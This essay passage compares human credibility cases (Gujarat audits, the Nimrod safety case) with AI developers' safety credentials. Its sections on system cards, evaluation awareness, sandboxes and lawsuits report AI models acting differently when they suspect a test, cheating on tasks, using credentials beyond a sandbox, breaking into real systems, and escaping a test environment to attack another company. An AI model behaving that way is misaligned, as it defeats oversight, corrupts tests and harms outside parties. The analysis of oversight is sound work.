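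These results complicate a point that Fricker makes at the end of her paper. She agrees with the philosopher Onora O'Neill that British public institutions rely too much on targets and tick boxes, and she wants them to account for themselves partly by telling one another things and being trusted to tell the truth. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when engineers checked their readings. Fricker could answer that she was defending only reasonable trust, and that the board had no reasonable grounds for trusting the auditors until somebody checked them. The old audits were also a tick-box exercise, which supports O'Neill, but the remedy that worked involved more measurement.

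### The Nimrod safety case

An organisation can also vouch for its own equipment with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. In September 2002 British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The people who write one are supposed to identify everything that could cause a catastrophe, judge how likely and serious each hazard is, and deal with it before it causes an accident.

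The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported a fire warning eleven minutes later, and radio contact ended five minutes after that. The aircraft exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

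Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger, so it had existed for years when the Nimrod's safety case was written. The purpose of the safety case was to identify such dangers.

Three organisations worked on the document between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a later lecture, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the document and that very few of them knew it existed.

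His review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning not dealt with, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hot duct was on both lists. At meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the danger from the duct as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports.

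QinetiQ's approval added no more support to the safety case than Goldman's doctor adds to his colleague's opinion by believing whatever the colleague believes. But with three organisations behind it, the safety case must have looked well supported.

### Pretence and complacency

Haddon-Cave found incompetence, complacency and cynicism in the making of the safety case, and these call for different verdicts. The clearest pretence was at the 2004 meetings, where he concluded that BAE Systems "deliberately did not disclose" to its customer how many hazards it had left open. If he is right, its managers presented the work as complete, knowing it wasn't, to get it accepted. That would meet the conditions for feigned credibility.

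They feigned having done the work. Haddon-Cave's summary does not suggest that they knew the duct might destroy an aircraft and hid the danger. They could hardly have known, since they had not assessed the duct properly. In Frankfurt's terms, they were bluffing. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised. That is an admission of bad work, but it leaves open whether anyone concealed anything.

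The failure of the ministry's team looks like complacency. Army Technology reports that the team's former leader said it had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The team believed what it signed, since people trying to deceive others about a hazard don't usually expose fourteen of their own side to it. But the team had made very little effort to check whether it was true.

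QinetiQ is the hardest to classify. Its representatives knew that they hadn't read the reports, and an independent adviser's signature normally indicates that the adviser has read them, so this looks like pretence. But Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and he called its approach lax, which is not an accusation of deceit. Someone who thinks of their signature as a formality may not realise that others will rely on it. To decide whether QinetiQ's staff feigned credibility, one would need to know what they thought they were telling the ministry when they signed.

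Complacency also made the pretence easier. Haddon-Cave reports a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A busy engineer who believes that an aircraft is safe may hide an unfinished analysis of it without any wicked intent, because he thinks the missing pages would have changed nothing. As far as the review shows, nobody set out to persuade anyone that an aircraft they believed to be dangerous was safe. The three organisations were mistaken about the Nimrod's safety, and so merely credible on that question, but some of their staff were pretending that they had examined it thoroughly.

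Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had come to provide "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". Length had in practice become an indicator property, although anyone with enough time can produce a long document. He was also wary of the diagrams, some of which he had seen run to yards, in which engineers break the claim that a system is safe into smaller and smaller claims. A reader can easily mistake a complicated diagram for a careful argument, and a writer who starts with "the system is safe" may look only for reasons to agree.

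Auditors often missed these faults because they checked whether people had followed the procedure for writing a safety case, rather than whether the case was any good. A former railway inspector had already made this complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground.

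Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would not begin by assuming safety, and making them short and easy to understand. He also wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. This is compatible with the lesson of Gujarat, where outsiders did the checking. Insiders have the close knowledge of the aircraft needed to write a safety case, but somebody who will not suffer for finding fault with it still has to check it.

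Changing who paid would not have been enough to save XV230. In Gujarat, the plants that paid for the audits wanted false reports, but the ministry that paid for the Nimrod's safety case had good reason to want a true one, because its own crews flew in the aircraft. It didn't check the safety case because it was so sure the aircraft was safe. A check would have taken little effort. Since 40 per cent of the hazards were still open, looking up ten at random would have given a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one open hazard.

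## What AI developers' safety credentials show

The Ministry of Defence had the Nimrod's safety case and could have looked up ten hazards in it. The public knows much less about how an AI company tests its models, and mostly has to rely on what the company says. AI developers publish policies, test results and promises, and name outsiders who have examined their models. A *safety credential* is anything of this kind that invites the public to regard the developer as competent and honest about safety.

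Nobody seems to have applied Miranda Fricker's term "mere credibility" to AI developers, so using it for them extends her idea. The nearest work is *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which asks what could serve as a general signal of trustworthiness among the people and organisations that develop AI. It points out that judging whether someone is trustworthy requires knowing their motives, which nobody can observe directly.

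A developer's credibility, like any speaker's, depends on the question. A company may know very well whether its model will explain how to make a known poison, but have little idea whether the model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It assesses each new model against this policy and reports the results in a *system card*, a long document published with the model.

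Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

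A framework is a sign of competence, since its writers need to know which abilities are dangerous. But the frameworks are public, and a careless developer could easily copy a good one. Applying it is harder, because test results seldom settle whether a model has reached a threshold stated in words. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the next version of the model, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult biological problem, and no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what score would have counted as reaching the threshold. He agrees that this model hasn't reached CB-2 and thinks Anthropic usually decides well, so his main objection is that outsiders couldn't tell if it decided badly.

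Developers also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Such updates may well be improvements, as people learn what is worth measuring. But a reader who treats a result below the threshold as evidence of safety needs to know that the developer set the threshold before seeing the result, just as Nguyen's doubter has to choose the target before anyone throws the axe.

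A system card is most informative about its developer's honesty when it contains bad news. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. In the June card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had done slightly worse in tests of its behaviour than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals while aware that they were transgressive. A company that cared only about looking safe would have had a reason to leave this out. Like an unfavourable conclusion in a drug company's own study, such a disclosure is some evidence of openness, though a company that knows readers value admissions can choose which ones to make.

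A careless developer with enough staff could run some standard tests and publish a model card as long as a careful developer's. It would have more trouble faking detailed claims about a model that the public can use, because outsiders can check whether the model behaves as the card describes.

### Benchmarks and safetywashing

In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) for prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will obey them. A good score suggests that the developer has made its model resist this attack. It is little evidence of the developer's honesty, except that the developer let somebody else set the questions.

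High scores on some safety benchmarks are also weak evidence of care. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. The paper uses the word "safetywashing" for misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

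Suppose a benchmark gives a model safety points for answering medical questions correctly. A company that trains a bigger model to sell more subscriptions will score better on it, even if the company does no safety work. If the correlation between ability and the safety score is 0.9, differences in ability account for 81 per cent of the variation in the score. All other influences, including how careful each developer was, account for the remaining 19 per cent.

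The bigger model may be safer in one respect, since it will give fewer wrong answers to people who ask about drug doses. But it would be a mistake to infer from the score that its developer is careful. If careless developers with strong models score as well as careful ones, then by Bayes' rule the score shouldn't change a reader's opinion of how careful the developer is.

Safetywashing can happen without pretence. A research team may sincerely think its benchmark measures safety without having checked what else would raise the score. If the public then thinks the team's company is good at safety when it isn't, the company is merely credible. The company feigns credibility if it knows that the score mainly reflects capability and still advertises it as evidence of care, even if every figure in the advertisement is correct.

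The study is more than two years old, and its correlations may not hold for current models and benchmarks, which have changed a great deal since. Anyone who introduces a new safety benchmark can still run the same comparison.

### Public promises

A developer can promise to be careful without knowing how, so promises provide almost no evidence of competence. They provide evidence of honesty only once people can see whether the developer keeps them.

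In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies, and eight more companies signed in September. The companies agreed to make sure their products were safe before release, to keep their models secure and to earn the public's trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they publicly disclosed about keeping each commitment. The scores varied widely, and protecting models from theft was among the weakest areas.

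The paper also points out that the first-round commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company whose models never passed that frontier could have signed without its promises ever applying to a model it released. A newspaper reader who saw the company's name on the list of signatories would have been unlikely to guess this.

A promise is useful to a hearer when it is specific and comes due soon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains a modest example. In September the company said it planned to assess the records of an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had reported while testing Mythos 5. Anyone can check whether that assessment has appeared.

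The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Such a pledge requires little of a company while its models are far from the threshold, so a careless company can make it as readily as a careful one. Some of the companies now make their willingness to pause depend on what their competitors do. There is a serious argument for this, since a company that stopped alone might lose its lead to a less careful rival. But the same argument applied when they made the pledges, so readers who gave them credit for promising to stop alone have reason to take some of it back.

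### Named outside testers

Developers also cite other organisations that have examined their models. Inviting someone who might find fault is a sign of honesty, and if the tester is good, its findings are also evidence about the developer's competence. How much the findings add depends on what the tester could see.

METR is an independent organisation that assesses what AI models can do. In the September system card, Anthropic judged that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research, and added that external testing by METR had produced findings consistent with this. METR (2026) reports that it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of access to the model.

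So Anthropic's judgement and METR's rested largely on the same evidence, most of which came from Anthropic. If the company's figures had been wrong, METR would probably have been wrong in the same way. On Goldman's account, METR's opinion therefore strengthens the support for Anthropic's by less than it would if METR had collected all the evidence itself. It still adds some support, because METR's staff know the field, could notice if the answers didn't fit together, and had some results of their own for comparison.

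METR discloses enough for readers to judge how independent its evaluation was. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) states that Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, and that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This arrangement avoids one fault of the old audits in Gujarat, where the plants paid the auditors. But Anthropic still decided how much access to give METR and could suggest how to word the conclusions.

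But METR does more than repeat what Anthropic tells it. In November it published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate as a factor of about 1.9, and disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for this kind of risk. A company that wanted only a flattering reference would have been unwise to let a tester collect figures that its critics could use.

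A careless developer could get a version of this credential with less effort by giving a respected tester a narrow question and a few days, then displaying the tester's name prominently. Most readers will remember that someone independent looked at the model, and few will check what the tester examined.

### What two indexes measure

Few people have time to read every company's documents, so researchers have begun to grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the latest edition, from July 2026, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about,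 and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | D− | F |
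| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers how well a company has prepared for future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. This is consistent with safety being easier to write about than to achieve, but the two grades measure progress on very different problems. A company could be as careful as anyone knows how to be and still have no adequate plan for controlling such systems, because nobody has found one.

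The index comes closest to comparing credentials with conduct in its assessment of leaders' public statements. It concludes that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how their companies behave commercially and which laws they support, and that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to what companies do.

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but publishes little. It also says that it cannot check individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", so a company that successfully feigned its credentials would get a good grade. By the earlier criteria for detecting a feigned sign, the graders have plenty of access and know how to interpret what they read, but much of the evidence is not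 independent.

Some of the indicators also measure agreement with the institute. A company does better if it answered the institute's own survey and if it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Someone who supports such a ban could still doubt that refusing to endorse it shows incompetence or dishonesty. The experts did not use fixed weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out how much these two indicators affected the results.

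The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted reports on themselves for the December 2025 edition. The project's team prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

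The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so part of the fall may come from harder questions rather than greater secrecy. The new indicators also affect comparisons of any one company's scores over time. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, considerably more than the average, so Meta probably did become less open relative to the others.

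*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, and all five ended up in the middle. It suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to aim for a high one. Spence's workers similarly get only as much education as the employer requires. If the companies are doing the same, a middling score shows mainly that they know how high they must score to avoid embarrassment.

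Openness is part of what Fricker means by trustworthiness, so a high score counts in a company's favour. But the index doesn't measure how safe the models are, and a company could score well by fully disclosing that it had hardly tested them. The project's own credibility matters too. The paper discloses that one of the project's researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

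### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons for some of the omissions they are criticised for. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. A detailed description of the company's defences would help such a thief. Publishing exactly where a model succeeded in tests on biological weapons could likewise help someone trying to build such a weapon.

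In the study of the White House commitments, the poor results for security came from scoring public disclosures, so a company that protected its model weights very well but told nobody could get the same score as one that left them unprotected. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by not grading spending on protecting weights, because companies so rarely disclose it.

A careless AI company can cite the need for secrecy about its defences as easily as a careful one can. If both kinds of company are equally silent, their silence gives the public no evidence about whether the model weights are safe.

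Security can justify hiding how a safeguard works, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding whether anyone outside the company has tested it, or how much of a document the company has removed. Anthropic's August report includes a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Commercial confidentiality is a weaker excuse. A company may be entitled to keep its training methods from competitors, but this gives the public no reason to believe what it says about those methods. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early attempt to work out how developers could prove what they say, called them trustworthy if they routinely give enough evidence for their claims. By that standard, a company could be trustworthy by making very few claims. Fricker's trustworthy informant is also willing to share what she believes, including things that nobody has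 asked her to prove. The paper allows for this, since it treats verifiable claims as only part of trustworthy development.

### When models suspect a test

A developer can test a model carefully and report every result accurately, yet still mislead readers if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

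Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *w* the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects one, and *u* the rate when it doesn't. The rate that testers observe is then

*aw* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If the model never suspects that it is being tested in ordinary use, its rate there is *u*. As *a* approaches 1, the test results increasingly reflect *w* instead of *u*, the rate the developer wants to know.

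A small experiment suggests that the difference between *w* and *u* can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on a task that gave it an opportunity to cheat. When the researcher added one line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 per cent to 53. The researcher calls the work very tentative, as it took only a couple of days, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

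Other testers have found that the newest Claude models often think about tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If, for illustration, a model suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs and cheated at peralice's two rates, testers would see it cheat in about 8 per cent of runs, although it would cheat in 34 per cent of runs when it suspected nothing. They would see the same result from a model that cheated 8 per cent of the time whether or not it suspected a test, so an accurate report of the result could not distinguish the two models.

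Anthropic tries to measure whether a model acts on the thought that it is being tested, as distinct from considering the possibility or concluding that it is true. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a definite choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's records reached this score, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

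A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, because it has less reason to hold back if it believes nothing is real. Tests can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured the system wrongly and the models were online.

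Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

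The fall from 39 per cent could mean that the new model behaves better, or that it is better at recognising this kind of test. Opus 5.5's figure was nearly as low, at 3.3 per cent, although that model scored lower for awareness. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the evidence is weak because the awareness scores came from different tests and nobody has shown how often either model recognised the sandbox.

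Outside testers face the same problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and whether they could tell such a simulation from real use. In a later assessment, AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and called for more research on detecting and reducing models' awareness of being tested.

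One remedy is to read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but this evidence is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report from December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that others can catch it when it does something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. As 凤凰网科技 reports, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified things out of it when told to. AISI hasn't established how often models leave things out unprompted.

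A tester who reads a model's reasoning is therefore in a similar position to Cyril, who has only Maud's manner to go by. The tester can see the evidence, but the model has some control over it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. If people take a developer's accurate test results as proof that it can guarantee this, the developer is merely credible on that question, however honest it has been. Anthropic partly guards against this by listing, among the limitations of the argument in its August risk report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but this doesn't help people who hear only that the risk is "low".

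### Unverified, inaccurate and feigned

An AI developer's safety credential is *unverified* if nobody independent of the developer has confirmed what it suggests. It is *inaccurate* if what the developer stated is false. It is *feigned* if the developer is only pretending to have the competence or honesty it suggests. Each finding requires its own evidence, but critics of AI companies sometimes move quickly from "nobody has checked this" to "they are only pretending to care about safety".

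Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. If the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous and 900 harmless, the new ones might block the same 100 dangerous requests and only 350 harmless ones, which would be a clear improvement. But they could also block 45 dangerous requests and 405 harmless ones, letting through more than half of the dangerous requests the old safeguards stopped. Both outcomes are a 55 per cent drop, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's claim, and anyone who has read only that figure should call the claim unverified.

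Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity incidents included an inaccuracy. In July the company described three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some records and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records, found no others as serious, and published its account in September. The July search had been less thorough than the company thought, a failure of competence that it noticed when an outsider was about to look. Nothing suggests that anyone knew of the fourth incident and hid it, and a company trying to hide one would hardly have announced it.

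Companies also make smaller errors. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, begins with a list of corrections. One of them updates an outside research group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. The list shows that the first version contained mistakes, but careful publishers also issue corrections, and a card without any may simply not have been reread.

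None of these studies and indexes shows that a developer feigned a credential. The closest evidence is the gap that the AI Safety Index finds between developers' reassuring words and their commercial conduct. Insincere leaders would produce such a gap, but so would a safety team that writes the framework and a separate department that lobbies against new laws, if neither consults the other. A company that drops a promise may never have meant to keep it, or may have changed its mind when competition became fiercer. Showing pretence would require evidence of what people believed at the time, such as a message in which the person who approved a safety claim admits that the tests didn't support it.

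The public can decide how much to rely on a company without first settling whether the company is sincere. A patient can decline to take an untested drug without calling the manufacturer a fraud. Similarly, a government could refuse to depend on an unverified claim about a model while accepting that the model's developers are probably sincere.

A developer can also feign honesty about risks in a statement that outsiders could verify word for word. Suppose it gives an outside tester two days with a model, knowing that the dangers it worries about would take weeks to find. It then announces, truthfully, that independent experts examined the model and found no serious problems.

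## What would make AI safety credentials hard to fake

The announcement about the two-day test contains nothing false, but it might still be illegal in California. A 2025 state law, SB 53, forbids AI developers from misleading people about the most serious risks from their models, and a true statement can mislead. A developer that expects a penalty has a reason not to fake a safety credential. Faking one is also harder to get away with if auditors can inspect the developer's work, or if employees and victims can report what went wrong. Outsiders can also watch for acts that would be too expensive for a developer that was only pretending.

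### Penalties for misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

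A risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The act would not cover a misleading claim that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers.

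The ban exempts a statement that the developer both made "in good faith" and had grounds for, in that it "was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer in the two-day case could not plead good faith, because it knew that the test was too short. The Ministry of Defence team that approved the Nimrod's safety case did believe the aircraft was safe, but it had hardly checked. An AI developer that reassured the public on a similar basis could be liable even if it believed what it said, so the act also covers some speakers who are merely credible through carelessness. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill. The exception still has a good purpose, because a developer that risked a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as it could.

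The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to another analysis of the bill by the California Legislature. The act also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading the public, but it sets no penalty for those that do.

The reduction matters less than it might seem, because even $10 million is a small sum for these companies. Suppose a misleading safety claim would win a company $50 million in contracts and cost $1 million to prepare. Under the earlier formula, a company that faced no penalty would gain on average unless its chance of being exposed was at least 98 per cent. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 96 per cent, and a $10 million fine would lower it to 82 per cent. Several misleading statements could bring several fines,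 and an exposed company would probably also lose customers, which may deter it more than the fines do.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's act. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, a tenth of the original maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

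Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with a state office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets "a civil penalty of one thousand dollars for each day" that a company fails to file one or "fails to correct false information". A company that left a false entry uncorrected for a year would owe $365,000. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

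The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or giving incorrect or misleading information in response to the Commission's requests. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion the maximum is $300 million, which would lower the threshold in the example to 14 per cent. But the duty to answer accurately covers only what a company tells the Commission, so a developer that told the Commission the truth and misled newspapers could be punished only under other laws.

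Older laws may matter more than any of these. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure enclosures. The suit relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to misleading assurances from any business and let the state ask a court to make OpenAI stop the conduct as well as pay.

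OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Florida had also sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI may defeat these accusations, but a lawsuit can produce evidence of pretence that published documents almost never contain, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages. California has not got far in obtaining such messages yet. According to its complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

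### Audits

A fine deters a developer from misleading people only if somebody is likely to find out. Auditors could make discovery more likely, even before anyone is hurt. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts check developers' claims about safety and security using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would examine the models' internals, read records of how the company makes decisions, interview staff, and find out how computing power is divided between projects.

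The value of an outside audit depends on how well it separates careful developers from careless ones. In an example with invented figures, a reader starts out thinking a developer is as likely to be careful as careless. If 95 per cent of careful developers and 80 per cent of careless ones would publish a reassuring report on their own safety work, then by Bayes' rule such a report should raise the reader's probability that the developer is careful from 0.5 to only 0.54. If 90 per cent of careful developers and 30 per cent of careless ones would pass an outside audit, a pass should raise it from 0.5 to 0.75. The audit is better evidence because most careless developers would fail it, even though fewer careful developers would pass it than would publish a report.

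| Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers | Careful | Careless | Chance that such a developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a reassuring report | 95 | 80 | 0.54 |
| Pass an outside audit | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Do both, if the two are unrelated | 85.5 | 24 | 0.78 |
| Do both, if every developer that passes also publishes | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |

Publishing a report and passing the audit probably go together, even among equally careful developers. A company that keeps tidy files and knows what reviewers look for will find both easier, and an auditor who is short of time may copy figures from the report. A reader who has seen both can treat them as separate pieces of evidence, and arrive at 0.78, only if careless developers that publish a report are no more likely to pass the audit than careless developers that don't, and the same holds among careful ones. If every developer that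 passes the audit also publishes a report, the report adds nothing, and the reader should stay at 0.75.

The four percentages alone are consistent with any answer from 0.74 to 0.90. But the answer would be near 0.90 only if most of the careless developers that publish reports also failed audits, which would be a strange coincidence.

The example also assumes a good audit. If a lenient auditor passed 80 per cent of careless developers, a pass would be worth 0.53, slightly less than the company's own report. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they inspect chooses and pays them, as the Gujarat experiment showed. Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also suggest urgently looking for other ways to pay for audits, and creating a body that audits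 the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

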